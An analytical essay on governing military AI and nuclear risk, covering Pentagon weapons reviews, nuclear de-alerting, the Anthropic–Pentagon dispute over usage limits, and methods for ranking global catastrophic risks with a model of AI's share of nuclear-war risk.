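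*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this review from two others. A legal review, which the Pentagon has carried out since 1974, checks whether troops could use a weapon lawfully. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do and where it fails.

The directive's main weakness is how it handles AI that changes over time. It calls for a new review after a substantial change to a system, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that it does not define "substantial" or say how often testers should recheck a model that keeps learning. Even a small change in training data can alter a model's behaviour, and Wood and Hamilton note that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

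President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set the Pentagon an early-September deadline for updating the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described changes to the review as a proposal. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI, and a test range if Congress funds one. But its first aim is faster adoption, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy".

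Congress may go further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. Under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. Negotiators from both chambers have since worked on a combined defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text on 8 December. Neither the draft nor the combined bill was law at that point.

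Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. According to CSIS, the group that coordinates autonomous weapons had a budget of $225 million in late 2025, and the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for it for 2027. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If testing capacity shrinks while purchases grow this fast, reviewers will have to examine each system less carefully or delay many of them.

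#### A comparison with Britain

Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 guidance a stronger foundation than the American directive, although it is not binding.

| | United States: Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Britain: 2024 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding within the Pentagon | Not binding |
| Who checks | Senior Pentagon officials and military testers | Proposes audits by third parties |
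| Operators | Must receive training | Proposes formal certification |
| Forbidden uses | None outright | Proposes bans on giving certain decisions to machines |
| Models that change | Review after a "substantial" change, which it does not define | Leaves open how to test them |

The two could be combined by having third parties audit weapons and making the results binding on commanders. Third-party auditors have less reason to approve a weapon than the officials who want it, but an audit achieves little if a commander can ignore the result.

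#### Rules based on how a system behaves

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose closer oversight of any military system that helps to choose targets or apply force, even if it only gives advice, and that depends on modern machine learning that brings particular risks. These risks include misidentifying targets and performing worse in unfamiliar places.

A neural network that schedules lorry repairs would not qualify, because it has no role in the use of force. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1980s, would not qualify either, because it homes in on radar signals by simple and predictable rules. Maven would qualify even though an officer makes the final choice, so we can apply the test without settling whether targeting software counts as a weapon.

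Their paper makes five recommendations:

- Governments should ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly limit its use for nuclear advice.
- A voluntary group of states should develop shared standards for testing and keep revising them.
- Armed forces should not let AI issue orders to soldiers.
- States should clarify when civilian data centres, models and researchers become lawful targets in war.
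- Universities and companies should disclose military funding and keep civilian research separate from military work.

One state could adopt most of the proposal alone, though agreement on the law of war requires other countries. It would not have to wait for shared standards, because under the proposal each government would test its own systems and keep the details secret. The ban on AI giving orders would be the hardest part to apply. If an officer approves a list of strikes every few minutes without changing it, the software is in effect giving the orders.

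#### Costs and evidence of success

Defence ministries and legislatures would have to act, and they would pay for test ranges, staff and delays. To save time, Wood and Hamilton suggest that military lawyers and experienced officers work inside defence companies and advise engineers during development, so that engineers learn of problems before they finish the design. These advisers could grow too close to the company, so separate officials should still make the final decision.

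A defence ministry could judge the rules by comparing a system's error rate in tests with its error rate in service. If testing is realistic, the two should be close. The number of reported incidents is harder to interpret, because a good reporting system may raise it at first.

### Does caution put a state at a disadvantage?

CSIS argues against delay because Russia is fielding autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, while the United States cannot learn as fast "by deliberating". Combat does expose problems that no test range can reproduce, such as new kinds of jamming.

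But a deployed weapon helps only if it works. Suppose one army immediately deploys a drone that succeeds in 50% of attacks. Its rival spends three months on testing first, which raises the rate to 70%. If both then make the same number of attacks each month, the rival matches the first army's total of successful attacks ten and a half months after the first army deployed, and then pulls ahead. In a war of a few weeks, deploying at once would have been better. In peacetime the delay does much less harm, because neither army is attacking anyone.

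The competitive argument is therefore weakest against measures that make a state's own forces more reliable. A commander gains nothing from a drone that attacks friendly troops or a warning system that mistakes clouds for missiles. CSIS itself recommends experiments in training exercises and careful analysis after each mission.

The argument is much stronger against limits that give up something useful. An army that required a live radio link to every drone would lose many of them to jamming, while its enemy's autonomous drones kept flying. A state might still accept that military disadvantage to protect civilians or avoid escalation.

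### Changes to nuclear forces

A state can also make its nuclear forces less likely to act on a mistake. Most of these changes would help whether AI, a faulty chip or a tired officer caused the mistake.

#### Ending reliance on launch on warning

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos whose locations Russia knows. Launch on warning would let a president fire them before incoming warheads arrived, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. American policy allows launch on warning but does not require it. In 2013 the Obama administration told planners to rely on it less, but US forces can still launch on warning.

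A president could take the option out of war plans and exercises and tell commanders to prepare to retaliate after an attack. Engineers could also disable the missiles so that crews would need hours to get them ready, making the change harder to reverse in a panic.

Suppose leaders face ten serious false alarms in a century, each with a 1% chance of causing a launch before anyone finds the mistake. That gives an average of 0.1 mistaken launches per century. If waiting cuts the chance to 0.2%, the average falls by four-fifths, to 0.02. Waiting would cut the average by the same proportion if AI changed the number of false alarms. If AI doubled them, the average would fall from 0.2 to 0.04, and if AI halved them, from 0.05 to 0.01.

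Military planners raise three main objections:

- An attack could destroy the silo missiles. American submarines, which carry about 90 warheads each, could still retaliate, but the chance that they will become easier to find is a reason to keep more than one kind of force.
- A rival might be more willing to attack if it knew that the United States would wait. It would still have to expect retaliation from submarines, so this objection also depends on how well they can hide.
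- In a crisis, both sides might rush to make disabled missiles ready again, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review gave a version of this reason for keeping missiles on alert. A change of plans alone avoids the problem, because the missiles stay ready, but a leader could reverse it in minutes.

One state can start a reduction in readiness that its rival then copies. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. The Cold War was ending and the American missiles were due for retirement, so Bush gave up less than a president would by doing the same today.

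A new order to planners would cost almost nothing. Retiring the silo missiles would save money, since the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that replacing them would cost about $141 billion. A state without survivable forces would first have to buy them, at great expense. Officials could check whether leaders had more time by running surprise exercises and measuring how long a leader can wait before losing the ability to retaliate.

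#### Separating nuclear and conventional networks

Separate satellites for nuclear and conventional forces make it less likely that an attack in a conventional war will look like preparation for a nuclear strike, whether a person or an AI chooses the target. The United States has begun to separate them, and in 2025 it gave Boeing a $2.8 billion contract for satellites dedicated to nuclear command.

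Networks shared by nuclear and conventional forces cost less, offer more backup routes, and may deter attacks because the enemy fears a nuclear response. Separate satellites also show an enemy what to destroy if it wants a nuclear war. That risk applies mainly to a deliberate attack, whereas separation mainly prevents a misunderstanding, so the choice depends on which a government thinks is more likely. An observer could partly verify separation by checking whether conventional units still depend on the nuclear satellites.

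#### Cyber defence and reviews of failure

In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported that testers had found serious security weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined. In one case, two testers broke into a system within an hour and controlled it within a day. Nuclear forces can limit the risk of hacking by checking equipment from suppliers, keeping backup communications that use different software, and hiring teams to try to break in. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernising American nuclear command and early warning would cost $79 billion over ten years, and much of that equipment needs protection from the start. Commanders can fairly object that each extra security check may delay a genuine order.

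A state gives up much less by reviewing past failures and fixing their causes. In June 1980, American warning screens showed thousands of Soviet missiles that did not exist. A faulty chip had put random figures into a routine test message that looked like a real attack warning. Engineers changed the message and added checks for errors. After the training tape caused the false alarm of 1979, the Air Force moved such tests to a separate building. Neither fix limited what the armed forces could do, so the competitive argument does not apply to these fixes.

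A review team could look for similar faults before they cause an alarm. Congress ordered an independent review of this kind in the defence act for 2022. A review's success is hard to measure because the worst accidents are rare, but reviewers can plant faults in a copy of the system, count how many the operators catch, and repeat the test after repairs.

### Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can use their terms of sale to exclude certain military uses. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon excluded fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. But early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association.

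#### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum to remove its limits on the use of its AI. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covered the possible use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to fill government orders. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk and turned to other companies, and Anthropic sued.

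The June memorandum turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. Contracts must prevent companies from blocking, disabling or materially changing an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. They must also buy models from several suppliers, which weakens any one company's bargaining position.

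The government has a good reason to stop a supplier from switching off a system during a battle, since a shutdown could kill the soldiers who rely on it. It is also reasonable for elected leaders, rather than company executives, to decide how a country fights. But a company can give up any power to disable models it has already sold and still refuse to sell models for autonomous weapons, so the two issues need separate rules.

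#### Does refusal reduce the risk?

Earlier cases suggest that when one company gives up military work, another usually takes it over. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse, Palantir took on much of the work, and US forces used Maven against Iran eight years later.

Refusal is even less effective when anyone can download the model. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but researchers linked to China's army used one of them to build a military tool called ChatBIT.

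A company's refusal to supply a model can also increase the risk. For example, a refusal might leave an armed force without a comparable model for six months of a five-year programme. If the replacement is equally safe, the refusal removes 10% of the programme's risk. If the replacement makes dangerous errors 20% more often, the programme's total risk rises by 8% despite the six-month gap.

Refusal works better when a company has few competitors, or when its competitors adopt the same limit. It may also affect the terms other companies get. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement with the Pentagon banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Those terms are probably weaker than Anthropic's, because a person can be responsible for a weapon that chooses its own targets. But they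 suggest the Pentagon may accept some limits if it can describe them as existing policy.

Refusing can cost a company a lot of money. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a company that refuses may lose other government business too. It also cannot easily tell whether its refusal worked, since it may not see what happens on classified networks. The best evidence of success would be a lasting change in the government's rules or in several suppliers' contracts.

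Companies that do sell to armed forces can still reduce the risk. They often know a model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so they can state the conditions in which they tested it and refuse only the uses for which it is unreliable. They could also promise to report any dangerous fault they find later. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. A report will help only if someone can act on it quickly. Because the June memorandum requires government approval for major changes, the Pentagon would need an officer on duty who can approve an urgent repair or take the model out of service.

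## How are global catastrophic risks compared?

A government can't spend the same money on both better warning systems or military hotlines and vaccines or asteroid surveys. To choose between them, officials have to compare dangers that have very different causes and, in many cases, no precedent. Researchers use several methods to do this, and a risk that ranks high under one can rank low under another.

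### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a war has a 1% chance of breaking out this century and would kill 100 million people, its expected loss is one million deaths. A disease that is certain to kill one million people has the same expected loss. The calculation puts different kinds of danger on one scale and gives officials a reason not to ignore a disaster merely because it is unlikely.

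But for most global risks, nobody knows either number well. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* describes three obstacles: a lack of historical data, links between different risks, and losses so large they may be infinite.

Asteroid impacts are among the easiest risks to assess, because physicists understand collisions and astronomers can count the objects that might hit the Earth. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) discusses a study that calculated the chance of an impact releasing at least 200 megatons of energy. The study found that an asteroid only 300 metres across could release that much, whereas earlier studies had put the minimum at one kilometre. But nobody knows how many people such an impact would kill, or how well civilisation would recover. Baum and Barrett consider the aftermath of catastrophes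 the largest uncertainty in the field.

Infinite losses cause a different problem. If humanity could otherwise survive forever, extinction might destroy infinite value. Any measure that made extinction slightly less likely would then have infinite expected value, so the calculation would give the same result for strong and weak measures.

### Expert estimates and forecasting tournaments

When there are too few past events to calculate how likely a catastrophe is, researchers can ask people to estimate the probability and take the median answer. In a forecasting tournament, participants also explain their reasoning, read each other's arguments and earn rewards for accuracy.

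The largest forecasting tournament on these risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. In a summary of the results, Hadshar warns that this scoring method may measure how well people know their peers. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

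*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views over four months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that current trends would continue, though taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical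 Olympiad by July 2025, when one did.

Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so that mistake does not show that the experts are right about catastrophe. But it suggests that the superforecasters' figure for AI is too low by their own reasoning. In a follow-up survey, they put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AI could replace human labour by 2070, more than four times their unconditional estimate. Faster progress makes that condition more likely.

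Estimates of nuclear risk can differ even more. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a person in London would die from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest, judging by the figures in Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). A median doesn't show this disagreement, so a ranking should also report the spread.

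### Published estimates for three risks

A later study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median estimate was 5%, and the superforecasters' was 1%.

The table sets these results beside the 2022 tournament and the estimates that Toby Ord published in 2020.

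| Risk | Who made the estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 2045 | 5% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 2045 | 1% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 4% |
| Pandemics | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 1.8% |
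| AI | Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI | AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Nuclear war | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 3.3% |
| AI | Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |

The estimates for nuclear war in the last column, 5% from the experts of 2024 and 4% from the superforecasters of 2022, are not directly comparable. The experts' estimate covers 21 years and the superforecasters' about 78. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 5% by 2045 would become about 17% by 2100. The experts were also estimating a much less deadly event, which should be more likely, so the two groups may disagree by less than the gap between 17% and 4%, though the published figures are not enough to calculate how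 much less.

The ranking can also reverse depending on which outcome is compared. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. But they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%), which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Ord's estimates are not directly comparable with either set because they cover existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

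Even forecasters of the same type can give inconsistent answers. In 2022 superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1.8%. Two years later another group gave only a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045. Any war that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, would also pass the lower threshold, so the second figure should have been higher over the same period. The five-year difference in end dates explains some of the gap, and the two groups had different members, but the comparison shows that a difference of one percentage point between forecasts means little.

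The pandemic figure has its own weakness, because participants did not debate their answers on pandemics as they did those on AI and nuclear war. The organisers left pandemics out of the tournament's main catastrophe questions because funders feared that the discussion would spread dangerous information, and asked about them in a single survey afterwards.

### Shared systems and combined assessments

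Some researchers compare how catastrophes unfold rather than how likely they are. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the human failure to prevent or limit it. In an asteroid disaster, for example, the food system collapses because dust blocks the sunlight crops need, winds carry the dust around the globe, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

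Sorting eight scenarios this way showed that asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war could all cause famine by blocking sunlight, a connection that a ranking by probability would not reveal. The third part also separates disasters that otherwise look alike. A pandemic that starts because a government neglected animal health may spread in the same way as one that starts with a laboratory leak, but the two need different prevention.

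The classification contains no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide whether to spend more on asteroids or on nuclear war. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure does not deserve priority simply because it is relevant to several risks. They left prevention failures out of their main table because including them would have divided each scenario into too many smaller ones.

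Baum and Barrett want to analyze the risks and the possible responses together, in what they call an integrated assessment. Analysts would estimate the size of each risk, list the actions that could reduce it and calculate how much each action would help. They would then choose the set of actions that reduces total risk the most within a fixed budget. Several inexpensive actions may together reduce risk more than one action that uses the whole budget.

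An integrated assessment can also include side effects, which separate studies tend to miss. Suppose a measure cuts one risk from 3% to 2% but raises another from 1% to 1.5%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the measure reduces the total risk, but a study of the second risk alone would show only the harm. Baum and Barrett give the example of deciding whether to launch a superintelligent AI, which might cause a catastrophe or prevent several others. That decision depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without the AI.

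However, analysts need even more numbers for this than for expected loss, including some for how risks affect each other. Baum and Barrett describe their paper as initial work towards such an assessment. Analysts can use less precise numbers to evaluate actions that reduce several risks at once, because those actions can be worthwhile whichever risk is larger.

### The US government's assessment

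In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an official assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND, a research organisation, to support the work. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards and gives estimates of likelihood only "where feasible". Its authors, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), could put useful numbers on some hazards but not others:

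- **Asteroids and comets:** an object about 300 metres across, which could devastate a country, hits the Earth roughly every 100,000 years. One about three kilometres across, which could devastate the whole world, hits every 10 million years.
- **Supervolcanoes:** the largest type of eruption occurs about once in 15,000 years.
- **Climate change:** the chance of more than 4°C of warming is below 1%.
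- **Nuclear war:** published estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80%.
- **Pandemics:** there is strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence about laboratory accidents or engineered diseases.
- **AI:** the likelihood of a catastrophe is "deeply uncertain".

Willis and colleagues compared the hazards by four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's life. They also compared how widely the harm would extend and how good the evidence was. They decided not to rank the hazards by probability. They argued that the evidence was too thin for several of them, and that a single number would leave out more than it conveyed about such different processes.

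This avoids false precision and helps officials match their work to the evidence, making detailed plans where it is good and funding research where it is poor. But officials with a fixed budget must still divide it among the hazards, and every division implies some judgement about probability. An explicit estimate with a wide range would at least let others challenge that judgement.

In the assessment, Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other five hazards because, unlike an explosion or a disease, it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol poured on a fire and expect it mainly to amplify dangers that people create, including nuclear war. They think a leader acting on a false alarm from AI is much more likely than an AI setting off a nuclear weapon by itself.

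They also found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. AI has advanced a lot since 2024, so this judgement now deserves less weight than their account of how AI could worsen other risks, which does not depend on AI being that powerful.

### What the next dollar would achieve

The largest risk is not always the best place to spend more money. Baum and Barrett note that an action may do little to reduce a large risk, or may cost too much. They measure an action's value by how much it reduces the probability of catastrophe, divided by its cost. If two actions would prevent equally severe catastrophes, analysts can compare them without deciding how bad a catastrophe would be, which also avoids most of the problems caused by treating losses as infinite.

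Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, often use a related test of scale, tractability and neglectedness. It multiplies three ratios:

- **Scale:** harm avoided for each 1% of the problem solved
- **Tractability:** percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in effort
- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in effort for each extra dollar

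The percentages cancel out, which leaves the harm avoided per extra dollar. The result describes the next dollar, and it changes as spending grows.

Suppose risk A has an expected loss of 100 million deaths and the world spends $1 billion on reducing it. Risk B has an expected loss of 10 million deaths, and the world spends $10 million. For both, a 1% increase in spending removes 0.05% of the risk. An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 0.1% and saves 5,000 lives on average. The same sum raises spending on B by 10% and saves 50,000. The next $1 million therefore saves ten times as many lives if it is spent on B, even though A is ten times as large.

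The forecasters of 2022 drew a similar distinction between extra and total spending. When they divided an extra $10,000 between risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. In the survey after the tournament, they also divided $50 billion as if nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks, and the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that they considered AI underfunded compared with nuclear risk, even though they thought it should receive less in total.

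The test has several weaknesses. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it, in which case low spending is a poor reason to spend more. Analysts also have to decide what counts as effort. If missile submarines deter nuclear war, for instance, the world already spends tens of billions of dollars a year on preventing it. The figures for B also would not hold for a gift of $1 billion, which would multiply spending by about a hundred and soon exhaust the best projects.

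### Ethical choices in a ranking

A ranking also depends on whether it includes future people. Willis and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 80 trillion people could live in the future. For example, there might be a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million people but from which humanity recovers, and a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction. If only people alive today count, the expected loss is one million lives from the war and about 82,000 from extinction. If future people who would never be born also count, the expected loss from extinction rises to about 800 million lives, and extinction ranks above the war.

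People who give future lives full weight therefore tend to rank extinction far above every other risk. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% disaster. Baum and Barrett object that this assumes the survivors would recover. If they never did, the smaller disaster could be almost as bad as extinction, so a ranking based only on extinction would underrate nuclear war.

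Whether a donor focuses on extinction or on people alive today strongly affects how AI ranks. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on these risks, has written that for every known risk, except possibly advanced AI, extinction is much less likely than a global catastrophe that people survive. A donor who cares mainly about extinction will therefore tend to favour work on AI, while one who cares mainly about people alive today has more reason to fund work on wars and pandemics that would leave many survivors.

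Many people reject the idea that possible future lives should outweigh present ones. Willis and colleagues quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Under other ethical theories, people have special duties to their own communities or to those already suffering. These theories fit many people's moral intuitions better, but they give officials less guidance on how to divide a budget. A compromise is to discount future lives. At a rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, so the distant future has almost no effect on the calculation.

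Risks are also hard to compare when their probabilities are very small. Baum and Barrett imagine a choice between certainly saving one person and a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If only people alive today count, the second option saves about 0.8 lives on average, so the certain rescue is slightly better. If 80 trillion future people count too, the second option saves about 8,000. But nobody can measure a probability that small, and a small error in a guess could change the answer. Baum and Barrett consider the choice unresolved, partly because saving one person may also have lasting effects.

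Small risks add up, so a government that ignores all probabilities below some limit could overlook a large combined risk. If the limit were one in 1,000, it would ignore a thousand independent dangers that each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, even though together they carry a chance of about 10%.

### Criticism of the field

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that methods for studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might increase harm. They criticise vague definitions, weak tools for assessing risk and too little attention to the dangers of extreme preventive measures. For example, a government convinced that extinction was near might claim emergency powers that created new dangers.

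Cremer and Kemp mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which defines existential risk by the loss of a hugely valuable future. In that future, advanced technology lets enormous numbers of people, perhaps no longer biologically human, live very good lives. In a 2024 version of the paper, they argue that most people do not share these values, and that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk. If they are right, a ranking that looks like a technical result may partly reflect the ethics of a small group.

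Defenders reply that an unpopular ethical view can still be correct, and that a forecaster's unusual values do not make a forecast of nuclear war less accurate. They add that the field's main priorities make sense under many ethical views. Suppose a war would kill 100 million people, and a measure reduces the chance of that war by one in 100,000. The measure saves 1,000 lives on average. If a government is willing to pay $10 million to save a life, close to the figure US agencies use, the measure is worth $10 billion even without counting future generations.

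This reply is convincing on whether governments should work to prevent global catastrophes, but less convincing on how they should rank them. The war in the earlier example ranks above extinction under one ethical view and far below it under another. Researchers could address much of the criticism by publishing rankings under several ethical assumptions and showing which results stay the same. Willis and colleagues took a step in this direction by designing their assessment to be acceptable to people with different ethical views.

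### Why military AI fits these lists badly

Most of these methods start from a list of separate risks, each with its own cause. Military AI is hard to place on such a list because, as Maas and colleagues argue, it matters more as a risk factor than as a direct cause.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 5%, and that without military AI it would be 4%. A list of direct causes would show nuclear war at 5% and leave out military AI, so anyone using it to look for ways to reduce the risk could miss the fifth that military AI adds. A list that gave military AI its own entry would show nuclear war at 5% and military AI at 1%. These add up to 6%, although the chance of nuclear war is still 5%.

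Existing work allows both mistakes. RAND's assessment covers six hazards, including AI and nuclear war but not military AI, and its chapters on AI and nuclear war both describe how AI affects nuclear war. Avin and colleagues list "weaponised artificial intelligence" and nuclear war as separate scenarios, so a war that began with a false alarm from military software could fit either. In the 2022 tournament, some participants named nuclear and biological weapons as ways AI might kill people on a huge scale, so their forecasts for AI may include deaths they also counted under nuclear war or pandemics.

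A more accurate ranking lists nuclear war once and estimates the AI-attributable share, which is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if military AI did not contribute to it. In the example, that share is 20%. Shares for different factors can overlap. If a war requires both a false alarm from AI and a policy of launching on warning, removing either would prevent it, so the war counts towards both shares. The shares can therefore add up to more than 100%, and analysts should not sum them as if they were parts of a whole.

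The overlap matters less when officials compare measures instead of risks. If an independent warning system cuts the chance of nuclear war by half a percentage point, that benefit is the same whether officials fund it as AI safety or nuclear policy. But to predict the benefit of a measure that works only on AI, officials need to know how much AI contributes to the risk. None of the estimates in the table separates out that share, so anyone ranking military AI has to assume one.

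## Which factors decide how high military AI should rank?

The share of nuclear risk attributable to AI depends partly on how states run their nuclear forces. This share can determine whether work on military AI should be funded before or after other work on nuclear war. Other unknowns, such as the number of deaths, matter only in some comparisons.

### Conditions that shape the danger

Maas and colleagues list six conditions that affect how dangerous the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is:

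- **Force posture:** An AI error is more dangerous if a state keeps its missiles ready to fire within minutes.
- **Design and age of command systems:** AI may interact badly with old equipment that breaks easily. Designs also differ between countries. Britain's nuclear command system supports no conventional operations, while China has weapons that can serve both purposes.
- **Resistance to cyber attack:** Even extensive testing by friendly hackers cannot find every flaw. A government's beliefs matter too, because one that feels vulnerable may act rashly even if its systems are sound.
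- **Willingness to deploy early:** Some governments may put AI into or around nuclear command before it is reliable.
- **Dialogue and arms control:** Rivals that talk to each other have more chances to stop an escalation.
- **Luck:** In complex systems some accidents will happen whatever people do.

A government can change its posture and its willingness to deploy early on its own and fairly quickly, by rewriting war plans and requiring tests. Replacing and protecting command systems is expensive and takes years, and new equipment can bring new faults. Dialogue needs a willing rival. Policy can't change luck, but a state depends on luck less often if it has fewer false alarms and more time to check them.

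Of the six conditions, only the willingness to deploy early is specific to AI. The other five would affect the risk of nuclear war even if no armed force used AI. A measure aimed at military AI therefore competes for money with measures that reduce nuclear risk from every cause.

### A simple model

The model below is illustrative, and its round figures are assumptions. It has four quantities:

- **p** is the yearly chance of nuclear war.
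- **a** is the AI-attributable share of that risk.
- **r** is the proportion of the AI-attributable risk that a measure removes.
- **L** is the number of deaths in the war.

A measure to reduce the danger from military AI averts p × a × r × L expected deaths a year, where p is the annual probability of nuclear war, a is the share of that probability due to military AI, r is the fraction of that share the measure removes, and L is the number of people a nuclear war would kill. Suppose that p is 0.5%, a is 10%, r is 2% and L is 500 million. Nuclear war then causes 2.5 million expected deaths a year, of which military AI accounts for 250,000. The measure averts 2% of those, or 5,000 a year.

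The yearly chance comes from *AMA* (Rohlfing, 2021), an online question session with the president of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Rohlfing described the figure as a judgment call and thought the chance might be ten times as high during a crisis. The death toll lies between the Cold War projections of 285 million and 600 million. The values of a and r are guesses.

Now suppose that another measure costs the same and cuts nuclear risk from all causes by 0.5%. It averts 0.5% of 2.5 million expected deaths, or 12,500. This general measure averts more deaths than the AI measure, even though it removes a smaller proportion of the risk it targets, because that risk is ten times as large. The AI measure would avert more only if 2% of a were more than 0.5%, which means a must exceed 25%. If the AI measure removed 5% of the AI-attributable risk instead of 2%, a would only have to exceed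 10%.

The death toll and the yearly chance of war both cancel out of this comparison. If a war killed 100 million people, the AI measure would avert 1,000 expected deaths and the general measure 2,500, so the general measure would still be two and a half times as good.

The death toll of a nuclear war does matter when comparing the AI measure with pandemic measures. Suppose a pandemic measure of equal cost prevents 5,000 expected deaths a year. The AI measure would match it if a nuclear war would kill 500 million people, but would prevent only 1,000 expected deaths a year if the war would kill 100 million. The dispute about nuclear winter could therefore change how a government divides money between preventing nuclear war and preventing pandemics, without changing which nuclear measure it should prefer.

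This holds only if both nuclear measures prevent the same mix of small and large wars. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* argues that the harm from nuclear war rises faster than its size, so preventing the largest wars matters most. Suppose that each year there is a 0.4% chance of a small war that kills 5 million people and a 0.1% chance of a large one that kills 2 billion. If AI accounts for 30% of the small wars and 5% of the large ones, it accounts for 25% of all wars but only about 5% of expected deaths. The two measures would then prevent the same number of wars, but the general measure would avert almost five times as many deaths.

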